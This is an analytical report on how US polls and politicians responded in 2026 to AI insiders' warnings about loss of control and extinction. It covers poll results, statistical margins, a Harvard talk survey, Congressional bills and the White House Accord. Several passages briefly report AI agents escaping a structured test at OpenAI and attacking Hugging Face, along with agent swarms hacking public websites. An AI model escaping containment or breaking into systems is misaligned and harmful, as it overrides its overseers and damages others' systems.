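| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs within ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
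| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024) | 47% (June 2025) |
| YouGov: I am concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |

Most of these rises are too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weakest for YouGov's question about the human race. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin of error on the difference between two polls is nearly 6 points.

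All of these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so neither that attack nor the September warnings can explain the results. Fear of job loss is a more likely explanation, since it grew more than any other worry Quinnipiac tracked. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and 64% were worried about job loss, the highest share for any of the 20 harms listed. Respondents also worried more about people misusing AI, for instance for crime or surveillance, than about AI "going rogue", which is closer to what Coxon feared.

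The view that AI does more harm than good was about as common in 2026 as in 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Gallup found that 40% of respondents held this view in 2023. The share fell for two years, then rose to 39% in 2026.

Publication dates can also mislead readers about when a poll was conducted. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruit people at random and found more negative than positive views in every one. The comparison came out on 16 November, but four of the five pollsters had finished interviewing by 19 July. One of the four was the Pew Research Center, which found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned. Pew published those figures eight days after Coxon's post, but it had interviewed its 3,488 respondents in June, so the figures can't reflect a reaction to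 the post.

Before September, many people also believed in the danger without treating it as urgent. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did put AI there. Most of the voters who gave AI a high priority therefore did not think extinction likely. A warning could have changed what people believed or how much they cared, and the autumn's polls mostly measured belief.

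### What people said after the warnings

Public First, a London polling company, interviewed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Asked to choose, 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred them to continue.

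Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day poll of 1,277 adults on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The rest were unsure or did not answer. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even if the true figure was much lower, the warnings reached a large audience.

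Other polls from that month also found support for slowing AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported a CBS/YouGov poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and most worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

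ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, a month after Coxon's post. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% thought AI was bad for society. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for harm to jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for greater inequality, and 33% for extinction, the lowest of the dangers asked about.

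The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on what a respondent has to say to be counted.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June (registered voters) | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
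| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | A high risk of extinction | 33% |

Quinnipiac's full question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reads the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but the risk they believe in may be very small. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be "somewhat concerned" about what AI could "potentially" do without considering the risk high. Results for the stronger answers were much more consistent, with between 33% and 38% choosing them in all three autumn polls, so it seems fair to say that about a third of Americans took the danger very seriously.

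The difference between The Argument's 27% and that third doesn't show that the warnings persuaded some people, because The Argument polled registered voters while the others polled all adults, and "likely" is a different test from "high risk". Different wording can produce much larger gaps even when opinion hasn't changed. In March, Quinnipiac asked people directly how concerned they were about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) asked people to pick any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and only 47% chose "concerned".

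The same mistake could also make it seem that the warnings reassured people. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was seven points lower. The pollsters' methods are a better explanation for the gap than a month of extinction headlines calming people down. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while YouGov surveys volunteers. Roser leaves volunteer panels out of the comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

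### Is the rise from 36% to 39% real?

The closest thing to a proper before-and-after comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos polls, which had asked about AI's impact on society since March. The share of respondents who thought the impact was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest share so far.

Each poll interviews a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different answer. Suppose that the August poll interviewed about 1,250 people, roughly as many as September's 1,277. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck alone, is then

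√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,250 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points. The real change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in eight. The true margin is probably a little wider, because weighting the samples to match the population adds some error. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed to interview nearly 5,000 people in August for a three-point rise to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

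Opinion may still have shifted. Three per cent of American adults is several million people, and a poll of this size is too small to reliably detect a shift among them. But opinion was already moving in the same direction. Quinnipiac's measure of harm rose by 11 points in 11 months, about a point a month. If the Reuters/Ipsos measure was rising at a similar rate, the warnings could account for only about two points of its increase. September's reading was the highest since March, but this adds little evidence of an effect, because a measure that rises steadily keeps setting new records.

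The question was not well suited to detecting the effect of these warnings. It asked about the impact AI is having on society, while Coxon had warned about systems that do not exist yet. A reader could accept everything he wrote and still be unsure whether AI is doing harm today. Half of the respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. People also had other reasons to change their minds between August and September, including the news about OpenAI's escaped agents and the campaign arguments over data centres, so even a clear jump would not have shown that insiders caused it.

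### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov's question about AI ending humanity is closer to what the insiders said. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Over that period, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The 19-point rise among liberals is a change of opinion, but it took place over three years in which the models improved enormously and Donald Trump returned to the White House with a policy of rapid AI development. If insiders had persuaded people simply because they knew the technology, conservatives would probably have moved at least a little too. Party loyalty fits the pattern better. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, which gives his supporters a reason to discount them regardless of who issued them.

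The partisan split appeared throughout the autumn's polls. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. Many Republicans were also concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of them thought AI was developing too fast, and in Politico's poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. More of those voters favoured a pause (44%) than continued development (40%).

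Poll percentages also don't show how concern about extinction fits with people's more familiar worries. The Associated Press interviewed some of the people who took the AP-NORC poll, and Fortune published the interviews in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about the possibility of AI killing people, he mentioned the film *Terminator*.

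### Believing the danger without trusting the people who describe it

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders meant it when they said the technology could kill humanity. 26% thought such statements were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

However, a person can think an executive is sincere and still not trust him to manage the problem. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 13% of respondents must have believed in the danger without saying that the leaders were sincere. They had presumably found their reasons elsewhere, perhaps in the summer's incidents or in films.

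Trust in AI companies was already low before Coxon became known. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic paid for the survey and wrote the report, but it had little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on its own industry. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of people had at least some trust in them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac has found that about three in four Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

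The September warnings did not visibly improve public trust, although no pollster has repeated the trust questions in a way that would show a small improvement. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Executives who say their industry is moving dangerously fast may even confirm the suspicion that it needs outside control.

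*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) shows in more detail how people reason about an executive who gives a warning. Between 23 March and 3 April, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions and recorded their spoken answers. One question quoted Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and a greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him to manage that risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to manage it.

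Musk is an unusually divisive figure, and people's opinion of him largely determined what they thought of his chatbot, Grok. It may therefore be hard to infer much about Coxon or even Amodei from their answers. Slingshot also asked about Anthropic, which the government had blacklisted for refusing to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Supporters of both parties praised the refusal, and some respondents counted the blacklisting in Anthropic's favour. That fits the theory that a sacrifice persuades better than a statement, but Slingshot told people the story before asking for their reactions, and most respondents knew too little about the individual companies to tell them apart.

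### What an hour of argument did at Harvard

National polls mix people who read a warning closely with people who glanced at a headline. A survey at Harvard University came closer to measuring the effect of the arguments themselves. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is an outside critic of AI developers and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

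*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered identical anonymous surveys at the start and end of the event. The main question was how likely future AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and respondents chose one of seven probability ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

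The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each answer range, rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. The median answer moved up a full range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but that can happen when only a few people near the middle change their answers.

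Estimates changed most among the 15 people who knew little about the subject. Their average rose by 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimate. The average changed by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but that is too few people to draw a conclusion from. Confidence also tended to rise, especially among those who knew little.

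The audience was not representative of the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were asked about the same statement in a 2023 YouGov poll. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some respondents may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, and 40 people who filled in the first survey did not complete a matching second one, perhaps because the talk had not impressed them. Soares was also assessing his own talk. The paper acknowledges the self-selection and the social pressure, and adds that results from one event with one speaker may not generalise.

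Even taken at face value, the result suggests why the effect of the September warnings is so hard to find. An hour of argument added eight points to the share of a willing audience that put the risk at 40% or more. Most people who came across Coxon's warning spent much less than an hour on it. The general public does include more newcomers, who seem easier to persuade, and many of them will have seen the warning several times. But a national effect of two or three points is plausible, and that would be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, concern about catastrophe also rose only modestly. The Harvard survey ended with the event, so it cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

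### Other countries

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, also from 13 to 15 September, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in these five countries and the United States, between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. In the United States, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

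Answers were similar in all six countries, even though the companies and most of the political argument are American. The warnings may have influenced opinion abroad as well as in the United States, or people in all six countries may already have been uneasy. Public First asked the same questions in each country, which allows a fair comparison, but it asked them only after the warnings, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

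British pollsters have made the bolder claim that the warnings changed what people do. In late September, Opinium asked British adults about their use of AI. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, as did around a third of people aged 18 to 34. The vast majority of them had cut back rather than stopped. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause the development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and another 18% wanted to stop it.

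Opinium's Priya Minhas concluded that the debate was changing behaviour as well as attitudes. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* supports the claim about attitudes. The claim about behaviour is harder to judge, because people are often poor judges of why they do things, and a question that mentions the warnings can lead them to give the warnings as the reason. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of the population still used AI every week and that the concerns centred on privacy and trust. This is compatible with Opinium's result, since someone who cuts back from ten uses a week to five is still a weekly user. Usage records from before and after 8 September would show whether people really cut back.

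## How did politicians respond to the insiders?

Members of Congress began responding to Jacob Coxon's post within a day, but by early December they had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. In the meantime, President Trump called the danger a hoax and signed a voluntary agreement with the heads of six technology companies, and his party lost both chambers of Congress. The warnings changed the way many politicians talked about AI, but their effect on what politicians did is much harder to find, because most of the bills already existed and other issues mainly decided the election.

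### Most of the proposals were older than the warning

Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September. By that Friday, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender reported. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to deal only with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems.

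Few of these ideas were a response to Coxon. Axios had covered the superintelligence ban on 3 September, and Lieu had introduced his bill in July.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Public before 8 September? | What it would do | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Yes, introduced 23 July | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee in late November |
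| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Yes, grew out of a June draft | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; limit state laws | Trahan is rewriting it, so far without Obernolte's agreement |
| Testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Yes | Create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Pause and superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Yes, reported 3 September | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Sanders was still arguing for it in December |
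| Catastrophic-risk bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks almost certainly under way | Make developers take reasonable steps against catastrophe | Talks at a standstill by 29 September |
| Select committee | Gallego (D), Lieu (D) | Apparently not | Give one panel responsibility for AI | Undecided |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim (all D) | Apparently not | Create a federal board with enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

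The kill-switch bill is more plausibly a response to an incident than to an insider's warning. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days is a short time to write a bill, so they had probably started earlier and used the news to launch it. Under the bill, developers would have to report incidents within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay $20 million a day.

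The bill would apparently not have applied to the attack. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and they ran on a model OpenAI had not released. An insider could have told the sponsors that some of the most capable models are still being tested, but the sponsors could also have learned this from OpenAI's disclosure.

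*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) claims that the warnings "breathed new life" into existing bills. That seems right, but the sponsors did not always rely on the warnings to make their case. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill, they wrote that incidents in which swarms of agents hacked into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* attributed the pressure on Congress to both the incidents and the researchers who had left. The senators' letter suggests that they thought the break-ins made a better argument than the resignations. It doesn't prove that the incidents persuaded Hawley and Blumenthal themselves, because a senator who wants to persuade colleagues will cite whatever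 those colleagues find hardest to dispute.

Republican leaders controlled the schedule and did not treat the matter as urgent. After Coxon's post, the House had only a few working days before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson used some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. He told NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", but rejected a moratorium because he thought America would lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the post.

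Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that the companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold, for *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterward.

### The Senate's bipartisan talks

The best prospect of a federal law that autumn was a negotiation between Senators John Thune, the Republican leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September, about two days after Coxon's post, that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

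The talks almost certainly began before the post, so Coxon may have sped them up but did not cause them. Senators from opposing parties do not normally produce a nearly finished bill in two days, and aides told Roll Call that this one built on legislation Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. By 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was describing arguments that had evidently come up before. No published account gives a start date for the talks.

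The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation for developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The government might also gain the power to block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in a federal court.

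In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. This federal preemption divided supporters of regulation more than any other issue. Companies would rather follow one national rule than 50 state ones, but if the national rule is weak, preemption leaves people less protected than before. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption on those grounds and wanted independent testing.

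The bill was also aimed at a somewhat different danger from the one Coxon mainly feared, which was loss of control. Cruz wrote that he wanted to address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which usually means misuse by people. A developer could comply with a law about weapons without doing anything to prevent loss of control, although the duty of care might have covered both.

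The companies that agreed about the danger also disagreed about the bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Two days earlier, Amodei's essay and Altman's reply had made the industry look united. A shared wish to "pace the frontier" settles very little for legislators, because a bill has to specify which agency decides, on what evidence, and what happens to state law.

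By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties had not reached an agreement, so his committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. He said he was frustrated.

The warnings may have made a deal harder to reach. They gave Democrats a reason to want a stronger bill, and many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won. A party that expects to gain seats in a few months has less reason to compromise now. Nobody involved has said publicly that this is why the talks failed, and the disagreement over state laws might have been enough to end them.

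On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state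 laws.

### The "hoax" and the White House Accord

Trump dismissed the warnings from the start. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he said that "a lot of negative forces" were talking about things that would not happen. The next day he wrote on his social media site that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his two impeachments. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

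Trump's post began by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." People usually trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests. Trump instead concluded that something so unnatural had to be a trick, and as president he could offer that explanation to millions of people at once.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, argued more carefully that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was advancing too fast, they could slow down by themselves, without using the government to restrain their competitors. Johnson adopted the argument and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Employees had tried to answer this argument in July, when they wrote that no company could safely slow down alone. It is still awkward for executives, because Sacks takes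 their warning at face value and asks them to act on it. It works less well against Coxon, who had left and could no longer slow anything down.

Johnson had suggested a summit between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. It took place over lunch at the White House on 29 September, and produced a document that the White House called a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and that became known as the White House Accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names the executives who signed it with Trump:

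- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use

Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies agreed to have strong internal controls and to let internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, so no agency can fine a company that ignores it and nobody can sue to enforce it. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

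The external auditors resemble the first step in Amodei's plan, though he wanted evaluators to have permanent access like an employee's. Neither Roll Call nor AP reports any promise to slow down, which was the point of his essay. The accord is about as legally binding as the voluntary commitments of July 2023, and AI had become far more dangerous by the time Trump signed it.

The warnings probably helped bring about the lunch. Johnson proposed it the day after the essay appeared, while answering questions about the essay and Coxon's post. But the accord also gave opponents of legislation an argument. Outside the White House, Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles by the industry and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess". Senator Brian Schatz, one of Warner's co-sponsors, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would restrain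 themselves at their shareholders' expense. The executives had asked for government involvement, but they were invited to manage the problem themselves and agreed.

### What a politician can do with an insider's warning

A legislator who wants to regulate AI can use an insider in at least three ways, one of which is to cite him as an expert. Few members of Congress can judge a claim about recursive self-improvement, and some do not want to try. A senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender it would be "a waste" for staff to spend time learning about AI when a select committee could do the work. Sanders, by contrast, cited expert opinion in early December, when he told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep expanding a technology that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say we cannot control. That description fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Coxon,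 so an insider is useful for this argument but hardly essential.

Insiders can also provide political cover more easily than outside critics can. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. A Republican who agreed with Sanders would have been in trouble with his own party, so it was much safer to agree with the head of a leading American technology company, even while the president was calling the danger a hoax.

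Rogers credited Amodei, which is the closest thing to evidence that Amodei's essay had more influence than the state lawmakers' similar letter of 4 September. This is weak evidence, because Coxon's post came between the two and had made the subject front-page news. Rogers was also running in a swing state at a time when most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. He may have wanted to take this position anyway and cited Amodei as a respectable reason for it.

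The third use is to quote an admission. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called regulating AI "so straightforward" because everyone wanted it, "including the industry". Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, did the same when he told AP that the companies themselves were saying there was a good chance human life would end if they succeeded. An outside critic who attributes this claim to the companies only has to show that they said it, rather than defend it himself. Critics and reporters can also quote admissions long after they were made. AP's December article cited Amodei's 2025 estimate of a one-in-four chance that things would go "really, really badly" and Musk's 2023 warning of "civilization destruction".

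Politicians could have done all of this without changing their minds. Rogers is the only politician quoted in the main reports from September who said that a warning had convinced him. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican with less to lose, publicly disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

### The New York hearing

Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, as did current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is one of the few times politicians could question both groups on the same day.

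According to KSAT, the departed employees described a reckless culture. Coxon told the Council that the companies "run on a startup mindset", in which people move fast and fix what they break later. This was harsher than his judgement a month earlier, when he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He also thought it "more likely than not" that people would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. The serving staff instead talked about how AI was already improving people's lives and about their companies' dedication to safety.

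Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked each company representative to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called this "flippant at best".

Menin was a little unfair, since Dwyer had just conceded that even a 1% chance would be intolerable, which is more than most industries would concede about their products. But Dwyer also said that developers should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control, and the obvious next question was whether OpenAI could make that case for the models it was training. A regulator with access to the company could check the answer, but a city council can do little more than ask.

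The Council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require a third party to approve AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines when a company breaks the law. Paying whistleblowers could bring out information about violations that employees now keep to themselves. It would not have helped Coxon, who reported no violations, and it would make an employee's testimony slightly less persuasive, since he might profit from it.

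Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had already moved to impose reporting and transparency standards on developers, as had governors of other states. State and city laws have limited effect, because a company can train a model in one state and sell it in all of them.

### Inquiries, and governments abroad

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the industry. A commission official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the September warnings from Coxon and Amodei cannot have prompted it. In late October, Curi described the inquiry as still developing and named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets. In Congress, Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", a phrase few senators would have used for an inquiry in 2023.

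Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already addressed the Council in July 2023, when the company was much smaller.

Trump agreed to prepare for AI accidents with China, America's main rival, while telling Americans that the worst of them were imaginary. In his "hoax" post, he wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Eleven days later, after the two men had met, the US government announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, Reuters reported. Amodei's third step was an understanding with authoritarian governments, but his proposal may not have prompted the agreement. Summits take a long time to prepare, and the summer's incidents gave both governments their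 own reason to want a way to contact each other.

The clearest response in Europe was the British government's October plan for rules on AI-related cyber incidents. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI bill. Committees spend months on such reports, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

### Both parties tell the executives to talk less

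By October many politicians were tired of the AI companies' leaders. Curi collected complaints about them from members of both parties, who objected to different things.

Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was bad at persuading the public of AI's value, and said its leaders were "tripping over their own shoelaces". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that Altman and others were asking the world to accept some bad outcomes in exchange for the benefits. He concluded that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe, and wanted the government to make the decision instead of the executives. Senator Bernie Moreno, the only one of the three whose complaint was really about the warnings, objected to Amodei's because they caused panic.

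Some of the irritation came from the companies' conduct. Amodei had attended the lunch on 29 September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. A few weeks is not long for a technical investigation, but the delay looked bad because Anthropic's chief executive had just asked the world to take AI incidents more seriously. Anthropic then annoyed some of its allies with a draft bill that would have overridden state laws.

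A warning can therefore backfire on the person who gives it without making anyone doubt the danger. People judge that person's conduct by a higher standard and take any lapse as evidence that the warning was insincere. The backlash fell on serving executives. Coxon faced little risk of it because he no longer ran a company, and outside critics avoided it because they had no incidents of their own to disclose.

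The executives' frequent changes of tone also caused trouble for politicians. Lawmakers told Curi that industry leaders alternated between predicting prosperity and doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Several executives evidently do believe that AI may cure diseases or kill everyone. But politicians need a position that voters can understand, and it is hard to explain why a technology that may kill them should be built quickly.

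### What the midterm elections can and cannot show

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

The main evidence for a mandate is an NBC News exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56%. Lau and colleagues describe the same finding as one about "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter who worries about electricity bills and has never heard of Coxon would give the same answer as one who expects AI to end the world.

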